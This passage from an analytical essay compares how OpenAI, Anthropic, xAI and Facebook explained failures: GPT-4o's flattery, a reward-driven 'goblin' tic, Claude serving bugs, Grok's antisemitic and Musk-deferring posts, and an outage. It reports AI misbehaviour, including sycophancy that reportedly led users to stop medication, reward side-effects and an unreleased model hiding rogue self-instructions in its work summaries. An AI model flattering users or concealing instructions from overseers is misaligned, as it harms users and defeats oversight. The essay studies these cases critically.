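The last question matters most in practice. People who had stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's advice were unlikely to read a technical post on OpenAI's website, and restoring the old model did not undo the advice. OpenAI wrote about risks to users in general terms but did not describe anyone the update had harmed. Much of what the public later learned about such harm, and about internal decisions on GPT-4o, came from journalists and lawsuits.

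OpenAI also said nothing about how the update might affect its business. Lambert disagreed with the many respected people in AI who, he said, believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. People who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories had told him that they didn't think about keeping users hooked at all, and heavy use raises OpenAI's computing costs.

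Lambert's evidence about the researchers' intentions is good, but it does not cover the managers who approved the launch, and he himself wrote that widespread use is ChatGPT's biggest advantage. A company can also drift towards flattery unintentionally if it keeps releasing whichever version users like best. OpenAI's own description of the decision fits this possibility quite well.

### The Nerdy personality

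In its short post of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. One of those it later offered was "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to be playful and enthusiastic and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also added a reward signal in training to encourage this style, and that signal led to the goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but they were not especially alarmed.

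The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI launched by March 2026. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports the figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A habit picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly, so OpenAI's staff examined how that personality was trained.

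OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is good evidence of the direction of the bias, but OpenAI did not publish its size. A tiny preference across most datasets would produce the same percentage as a large one.

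### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the goblins also appeared without that prompt. To find out why, staff tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the model had not learned to confine the habit to the situation in which it was rewarded. OpenAI gave only relative changes, but as a hypothetical example, if Nerdy answers went from one goblin in 100 to ten in 100, ordinary answers might go from one in 5,000 to about ten in 5,000.

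Reused training data could then make the habit permanent. OpenAI described a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a particular tic, such as "little goblin".
3. The model therefore writes the tic more often in its practice answers.
4. Staff reuse some practice answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitation.
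5. The model imitates them and produces the tic even more readily, including in the next round of practice answers.

The fourth step matters most for later models because they can learn the habit from saved examples of the answers the reward favoured, even after OpenAI has removed the reward. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins. They also found a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

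GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in public use, but in responses without that personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This would be expected if the habit had moved into the model or its data. It doesn't quite prove that the reused answers caused the goblin mentions, because OpenAI did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those answers. The company said only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, which seems fair.

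OpenAI had retired Nerdy in mid-March. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction telling that model not to mention such creatures. PC Gamer called this a band-aid. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as "asking the model nicely". Those descriptions fit the GPT-5.5 fix, but the changes to the reward and the data address the cause for later models.

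The essay's larger argument is about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips. According to the essay, a narrow reward and a model whose parts share what they learn were enough to produce the goblins, although many people have assumed that only a superintelligent machine could go wrong like this. The comparison is sound in that a reward can produce something nobody asked for. It is weaker on danger, because the model wasn't pursuing a goal when it mentioned goblins, and they stopped being a nuisance when staff told it to leave them out.

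OpenAI found the habit because a researcher happened to notice a few mentions of goblins, and the word was easy to search for and count. A reward could spread a subtler habit in the same way, such as agreeing a little too readily, and a word search would not detect it.

### An instruction that anyone could read

The public learned of ChatGPT's goblin habit on 28 April 2026, several days after the release of GPT-5.5, when people began quoting an instruction to the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* shows that Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, posted the line early that morning. Willison (2026) quoted it the same day. *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026)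 mentions a Reddit user who asked in a thread title why the model had a restraining order.

OpenAI published the instruction itself, so it was not leaked. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes that the company had put the file containing it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as part of the open-source release of its Codex software. Users read it there, though OpenAI had not drawn attention to it.

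The technology magazine Wired reported on the line that Tuesday. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), OpenAI did not immediately answer Wired's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a joke the same day that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI published its full explanation on Wednesday. Engadget inferred that it did so because so many people were talking about the subject, and a headline in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* said that the company "had to".

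The publicity probably determined when OpenAI published. It probably did not prompt the investigation, because OpenAI had retired Nerdy six weeks earlier, and one day is very little time for such an audit. OpenAI may have been planning to publish anyway, though it had said nothing when GPT-5.5 came out.

The dates of the two episodes are as follows.

| | Flattery | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the problem | 24 April 2025 | November 2025 or earlier |
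| First internal sign | Testers' unease, before 24 April 2025 | November 2025 |
| First public sign | Users' complaints, within days of release | Users' remarks after GPT-5.4, around March 2026; press reports on 28 April |
| Detailed account | 2 May 2025 | 29 April 2026 |
| Disclosure lag | More than eight days | Five to six months |

OpenAI published the goblin post one day after the press reports, which looks very prompt. But the post took much longer than the account of the flattery when both are measured from the first internal sign, although the goblins were a far less serious fault. The delay is easy to excuse, since staff did not know the cause until 2026 and nobody was in danger.

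OpenAI explained the goblins better than it explained the flattery. In the goblin post, it gave figures, named the faulty reward and described how staff had found it. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction to avoid mentioning goblins, so outsiders can check that the habit is real, though they can't inspect the reward itself. They could not test the flattering version of GPT-4o once OpenAI had withdrawn it.

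Being frank also did OpenAI little harm in this case, since the story made the company look clever and slightly silly. Gizmodo reported suspicions that it was a bid for attention, and Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that "it really isn't a marketing gimmick". Mother Jones was harsher, criticising OpenAI for seeking lighter regulation while admitting that it was still learning how its own models work.

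The omissions are smaller than in 2025 but similar in kind. OpenAI did not say how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins in absolute terms or who had approved the Nerdy reward. Although it explained the goblins in detail, it never addressed the complaint that had started the investigation, which was that users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar. Overfamiliarity is closer to flattery than to goblins and could affect how much people trust or depend on a chatbot.

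### What became of the promises of May 2025

OpenAI's long post on the flattery ended with a list of changes, and later documents show what happened to some of them.

OpenAI's clearest promise was to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. When Georgetown Law published its questions, OpenAI had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. A week later, OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of its next main model. The report gives sycophancy scores based on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower "thinking" version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

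OpenAI kept this promise, at least for GPT-5. The rollback also seems to have removed only the excess sycophancy of late April, since the GPT-4o still in use months later scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5. The new scores are harder to judge because OpenAI did not publish the messages or say how common sycophantic answers had been before. A 69% fall could leave many or few.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery the grader detects and keep the kinds it misses. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz accepted that the improvement was large but worried that targeting one behaviour would eventually make that behaviour subtler. The A/B figures partly address this concern because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI still used its own methods to decide what counted as sycophantic.

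Georgetown Law lists two public collections of sycophancy tests from outside OpenAI, one of them from Anthropic, and Lambert mentions a small benchmark called Syco-Bench. Anyone can use these to compare models that are still available. They cannot confirm OpenAI's percentages, which depend on private conversations, or show how much more sycophantic the April 2025 update was than normal.

OpenAI has since widened its testing to related harms, including some of the dangers it had acknowledged in May. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for people in distress, and it added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It published these results on 27 October, more than three weeks after people had started using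 the update.

OpenAI's promise of fuller information about updates has had mixed results. In 2025 Lambert wished that the flattering version of GPT-4o at least had an official name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* ties its safety results to the version shipped on 26 February 2026, which makes it much easier to know which model the results apply to. OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations when it announced updates. It knew about the goblins in GPT-5.5 before release, but explained them in detail only after users had found the instruction.

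OpenAI has also improved its pre-release tests, as it promised. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* estimates how often the model would break content rules on messages that resemble real traffic. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that it can't fully reconstruct the settings in which people use the model. In earlier research, it could still predict whether a new model would cause a very large increase in violations. This approach would also suit tests for sycophancy, since the 2025 problem appeared in ordinary conversations that the fixed tests did not resemble closely enough.

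The promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch is the most important one and the hardest to check, because outsiders rarely learn about blocked releases. GPT-5.5 offers a small test, since employees noticed its goblins immediately when they tried it in Codex. In 2025 OpenAI had set aside its testers' unease about an earlier model and released it unchanged. This time it acted on the reports, but it added an instruction rather than delaying the launch to retrain the model. That was reasonable for a harmless tic, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a more damaging habit in a model that users liked.

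OpenAI said it planned "in some cases" to let interested users opt in to "alpha" tests of a model before launch, a promise so loose that it would be difficult to break. Mowshowitz pointed out a more important gap, that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Mowshowitz quotes Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, as arguing that no training signal should come from users, because a model that learns from their reactions will learn to manipulate them. In its short post, OpenAI had promised only to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

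In September 2026 OpenAI went further than it had in either post-mortem by introducing a framework under which it intends to publish reports of misbehaviour sooner, even if it has not yet explained or fixed the problem (Pearl 2026, *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*). It released six reports at once. One describes 27 cases during training in which an unreleased model wrote what amounted to rogue instructions to itself, hidden in its summaries of its own unfinished work.

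Users could not have seen those 27 cases, so OpenAI's reporting of them is better evidence of openness than its explanation of the goblins. OpenAI still chose which incidents to include, and it published them after a summer in which several other failures of its models made the news.

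## Anthropic's and xAI's accounts of faulty software and prompts

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins mainly to rewards in training, whereas Anthropic and xAI have mostly blamed the software and instructions around their models. Such faults are usually easier to reverse than problems in training, and a company that finds one can say the model itself was sound. Anthropic published long accounts of this kind in September 2025 and April 2026. xAI explained three failures of Grok between February and July 2025, in posts on X.

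### Three bugs in August 2025

Early in August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from ordinary feedback, and it began investigating only late in the month. Its engineers found three separate bugs in the software that serves Claude. Anthropic explained the bugs on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

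The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's main models, to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for a coming feature that would let Claude read about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the misdirected requests got poorer answers. From 5 August, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its machines made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

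The misrouting affected some users far more than others because once a request had reached the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during those weeks had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were mostly unaffected.

The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely belong in an answer. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

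The third bug could make the software drop the most likely next word. Claude chooses each word at random from the most likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the top candidate sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so two parts of the program could rank different words first. In a simplified example, if two words have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4014, a step that rounds to two decimal places treats them as tied, while a more precise step ranks the second word higher.

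In late August 2025, the engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. For certain models and batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact search, which was slightly less efficient.

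### Why the tests and the engineers missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These steps did not catch the bugs. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". It also said Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so it could still give the right answer in a test despite the bugs.

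Random variation in test scores can hide such a bug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude normally answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone moves a score on a test of that size by about 1.8 points. If 16% are misrouted, the expected fall is still only 3.2 points, which a single run could easily miss. A programmer whose requests keep going to the wrong server would notice the problem much sooner.

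Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. The engineers could see complaints online but often could not read the faulty exchanges, which they needed to reproduce the bugs. The complaints were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

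Anthropic published its full account 43 days after the first bug went live, although it had acknowledged parts of the problem sooner. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier report of faults that had affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours. On 9 September, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) described two resolved bugs, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The post-mortem replaced that phrase with figures of 16% and 30%, which sound much worse. It also corrected the notice's statement that the second bug, the dropped-word fault, had affected Sonnet 4, where engineers had since failed to reproduce it.

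Some users suspected that Anthropic reduces Claude's quality to cope with heavy demand, which the company denied in both documents. Outsiders cannot check the denial directly, but the symptoms fit it fairly well, since inserting Thai text into English answers would not save money. However, the faulty shortcut was there to save computing time, so the search for efficiency contributed to the problem even if nobody meant to make Claude worse.

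Anthropic's evidence was unusually good for a company's account of its own failures. It gave dates and the share of requests affected, and published some of the code, including a short program that reproduced the shortcut's error. It did not say how much worse the misrouted answers were or how many people received them.

### A decision, a bug and an instruction in 2026

In March 2026, programmers again began complaining that Claude had got worse. This time the problems were in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced them to three changes, the first of which was deliberate.

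Claude Code has a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. In February, Anthropic set the default for its new Opus 4.6 model to "high". For some users, the model then reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to "medium". In its own tests, medium had produced slightly less capable answers with much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the program, and later made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

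On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in Claude Code. The software normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can refer back to why it made each change to a program. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, which reduces the computing needed for the next message. That copy has expired after an hour without activity, so the engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, to shorten what the model had to reprocess. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn of the session. Claude kept working but lost track of the reasons for its actions. The repeated deletions also made the temporary copies useless, and Anthropic believed that this was why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

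The bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

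The third change was meant to make Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, more concise. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, the engineers ran a wider set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

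### What the 2025 remedies did not cover

In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the live systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints. Seven months later, it again reported that early complaints had been hard to tell from normal variation and that its evaluations had at first failed to reproduce the problem.

The earlier remedies may still have worked where they applied. Anthropic said it could immediately rule out the software that had failed in 2025. The new faults were in a default setting, the handling of a conversation's history and a system prompt, all part of the product built on top of that software. A test that sends questions straight to the model can miss all three. Anthropic had an evaluation sensitive enough to detect the harm from the brevity instruction, but did not run it before release.

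Anthropic's new promises were therefore about the product. More of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and the company would run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable would reach users gradually, after a waiting period. The promises are specific enough that a repeat of the failures would be embarrassing, but outsiders cannot see whether the company runs the tests.

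A Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which are not part of the line with the word limits. Both claims could be true, because Anthropic had promised to revert one addition and the prompt could still have contained older requests for brevity.

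### "Gaslit" customers

The second account appeared 50 days after the first change, and many customers were angry by then. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives later attributed the trouble to changes they had made for users' benefit and listed in the public changelog. Several customers said they felt "gaslit". One complained that Anthropic had admitted the problem only on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

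Anthropic told Nolan that it had documented the causes "in full" and rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It is right about the lowered default, which it announced at the time. The complaint about the other two changes is stronger. Anthropic apparently did not know about the memory bug for much of the period in which it was reassuring people, which is different from hiding it. But customers were reporting forgetfulness and repetition they had seen themselves, and Anthropic had little basis for reassuring them before it had found the cause.

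The post's coincidence with the launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of a motive, since Anthropic had finished its fixes three days earlier and a post of that length takes time to write. Competition probably mattered more generally, because Claude Code's customers pay for it, use it for hours a day and can switch to OpenAI's Codex. Some told Nolan's publication that they had already cancelled. The 2025 faults had also coincided with the launch of GPT-5, which Willison considered the first real competitor to Claude for writing code in more than a year.

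Some critics thought Anthropic was short of computing power and had disguised a saving as an improvement in speed. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said it never intentionally degrades its models. In its post-mortem, it said it deleted old reasoning to shorten waits and lower costs for users. Those benefits are hard to separate from savings for Anthropic, because processing less text costs both the company and its users less. Anthropic's denial is also narrow. When it lowered the default, it did not alter the model, but it knowingly chose a setting that gave slightly worse answers.

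Outside measurements support some parts of the complaint better than others. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These changes fit the causes Anthropic named. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, far more than the 3% in Anthropic's test, but the two figures measure different things. Nolan also cites Veracode tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so those tests show a lasting weakness rather than a decline that spring.

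Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on the day it published its account. A little like Grossman's warranty, this partly compensated people whose allowance the bug had used up, but it did nothing for customers who had shipped faulty code.

### Grok and the employees who changed its prompt

xAI's Grok is available in a private app and also answers in public on X, where anyone can put a question to the @grok account. Its failures therefore spread quickly, and thousands of people can look for the cause.

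In February 2025, users noticed that Grok 3's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this on X, saying that an employee had thought the change would help and that xAI had reversed it once users complained. A day later he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture (reported in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, and elsewhere).

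Babuschkin gave two versions of how the change got through. In one post, he said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), he also said that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update, which would make them partly to blame. He presented the visible prompt as proof of xAI's openness, although the prompt told Grok never to reveal it.

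The fix may not have lasted either. In April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even when the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. If so, something else had, perhaps the model's training, but a few questions to a chatbot cannot establish what.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball salaries and the renaming of a streaming service. CNBC's reporters got the same answers. Within about two days, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person responsible or say what had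 happened to them.

IT-Online quotes the three promises that came with the explanation:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could review "every prompt change";
- it would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, since somebody had circumvented the existing process;
- it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

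xAI published the prompts almost immediately, and readers could see that they told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, as Newsday reported. The explanation itself had little detail. In February the offending text had been public because users extracted it, but in May xAI only described the instruction in general terms. It also left open why anyone would want to insert it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that Musk had often promoted the same claims about South Africa. That makes the political direction of the change suspicious, but does not show who ordered it.

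### Sixteen hours in July

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". PBS reported that xAI had added lines to Grok's public prompt telling it to assume the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI explained itself several times that week. Its first short statement, which Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, quotes, said that the company had acted to block hate speech and could quickly update the model "where training could be improved". On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. He also spoke of a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer. The full apology came late on Friday, 11 July.

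Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the apology at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code that feeds into the @grok account, and the update brought back old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. They stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account. By ablation, its staff identified three lines as the main culprits:

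- one told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- one told it to answer like a human and "keep it engaging".

xAI's account of how these lines worked is plausible. A bot that copies the tone of a thread will copy hatred from a hateful thread. If it must also be engaging and unafraid to offend, it may put those aims above its other rules. Once Grok had posted a few such replies, people came to provoke more.

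The timing is awkward for xAI's promise of round-the-clock monitoring. xAI says its staff saw the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, hours after the update. Sixteen hours after the 11 p.m. update was 3 p.m. the next day, so the chatbot's account kept running for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem.

### Was the prompt enough?

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech quotes. This was the most reassuring part of the apology, since a bad model would have needed retraining.

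The published prompts do not confirm xAI's account. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people was missing from the prompt history xAI had put on GitHub. The account could still be true if xAI had removed the line before it began publishing prompts in May and other code restored it in July. But in that case the published prompt was not everything Grok received, and the public could not review "every prompt change", despite xAI's promise that it could. Willison added that xAI published its prompts by hand, and recommended updating the collection automatically.

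Other analysts doubted that a few lines in the prompt could have had such a large effect. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism, and that if one could do it to Grok, xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. Mowshowitz was confident that the "politically incorrect" line that people first suspected would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Writing before the full apology, he presumed that xAI had also been retraining the model. He quotes another observer who had noticed a larger change two days earlier that removed the prompt's warnings to be careful with posts on X and search results.

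Some evidence also supports xAI's account. Mowshowitz noted that, by all reports, Grok behaved normally in the private app but not on the public account. That would be expected if the fault was in instructions that only the public account received, though xAI could also have used a differently trained model for that account.

The New York Times tested the effect of xAI's system prompts by putting 41 political questions to Grok under versions used at different dates. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts answered more neutrally. Even after these changes, Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompts did not fully control the model's answers. The test measured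 political slant and did not reproduce the outburst of 8 July.

xAI was therefore probably right that the old instructions set off the outburst, but its claim that the model was not at fault goes too far. A developer tests a model partly to learn how it behaves under poor instructions and hostile users, and Grok behaved very badly under both. xAI could have helped outsiders judge by publishing how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line. Will Stancil, about whom Grok had written violent rape fantasies, suggested another route. He offered himself to any lawyer who wanted to sue X and use discovery to find out why.

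### Prompts on GitHub, until November 2025

Within days, xAI disclosed further faults, this time in its new model, Grok 4. It said on 15 July that when people asked for the model's surname, Grok had none, so it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" joke and adopted the name. When people asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and matched its answer to theirs. As a remedy, xAI published new prompt lines, including an instruction to answer from Grok's own analysis and not from Musk's stated beliefs (Willison, 2025). This was a better disclosure than the others because anyone could read the exact change and test the result.

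xAI did not abandon the political instructions that had drawn attention before the outburst. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. In the New York Times's chronology, xAI withdrew that permission for a time and restored it on 15 July. Either way, the company evidently regarded the permission as policy and the three older lines as the mistake.

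Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers that November and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading chatbots. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, but not for developers who connect their own software to Claude. Willison had found that the published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

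xAI seems to have stopped soon afterwards. On xAI's GitHub page in late September 2026, the collection of Grok's prompts showed its last update as 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several of its other projects that summer. In July 2025 it had changed Grok's instructions at least three times in ten days, so it is hard to believe that it then left them alone for ten months. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major laboratory that published the prompts of its chat products.

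### Blame and recurrence

The companies' five explanations differ in how much they let outsiders check and in whom they blame.

| | Stated cause | Evidence offered | Who took the blame | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Three bugs in the serving software | Dates, shares of requests, code | The company | New complaints in March 2026, from other causes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A lowered default, a bug and a brevity instruction | Dates, the instruction's text, one test result | The company, which reset usage limits | A user's claim that requests for brevity remained |
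| xAI, February 2025 | An unapproved prompt change | Confirmation of text that users had found | An employee formerly at OpenAI | Another unapproved change in May |
| xAI, May 2025 | An "unauthorized modification" | The time of the change and a general description | An unnamed employee | Antisemitic posts in July |
| xAI, July 2025 | Old instructions revived by a code update | Times and three prompt lines | The company, though Musk also pointed to users | Two faults in Grok 4 within days |

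xAI was much the quicker of the two. It explained each incident within about four days, while Anthropic took six or seven weeks. But speed is a poor guide to quality here. Anthropic had to find several overlapping faults that showed up only as somewhat worse answers, and xAI was explaining posts that the whole of X could read. The quick explanations were also the thinnest.

Anthropic kept to the blameless style, while xAI blamed individuals in February and May. Blaming an employee does not explain why one person could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot used by millions of people. xAI's May statement more usefully disclosed that someone had bypassed the review.

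Both companies had further failures after promising remedies. Anthropic's second set of faults was in a part of the product that its first remedies barely touched, but the company again relied on customers to report the problem. xAI's failures came closer together, and each involved the text that Grok receives before a user's question. In February, reviewers missed a change to that text, and in May somebody bypassed them. In its July apology, xAI blamed a code update but did not explain how the update had got past the additional checks it had promised eight weeks earlier.

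## What Facebook and Twitter published about their own systems

Social media companies have sometimes explained their failures without a leak or a court order. Facebook published an account of its worldwide outage in October 2021 about a day or less after it happened. That year, Twitter published two studies that found its algorithms favoured some groups over others. Facebook had also released research on its feed and a report on its part in the violence in Myanmar.

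### An outage explained in a day

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for several hours. Facebook explained the cause the next day in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance, staff issued a command meant to assess capacity on the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. The command cut all the backbone's connections. Facebook had an audit tool meant to block such commands, but a bug kept it from blocking this one.

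A safety feature then made the outage worse. Some of Facebook's smaller facilities answer DNS queries, which look up the numerical address for a name such as facebook.com. A facility that loses contact with the data centres stops advertising itself to the rest of the internet, because its own connection is probably faulty. This time every facility lost contact at once, so they all stopped advertising themselves and other networks could no longer find Facebook.

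The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers use to fix outages. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. They then restored services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic could have caused more crashes. They had practised this in drills, though never for the loss of the whole backbone.

Facebook's account of the outage has most of what a good post-mortem contains, including why the safeguard failed. Facebook called the outage "an error of our own making". The remedies were vague, mainly more testing and drills.

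Facebook could hardly have hidden the outage. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, saw Facebook's addresses vanish and described this in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. Krebs on Security (2021) noted Cloudflare's write-up at 8:32 p.m. Eastern time that day and Facebook's first post three hours later. In APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, a network specialist dismissed a statement from Facebook as "corporate blather" and turned to Cloudflare for the facts.

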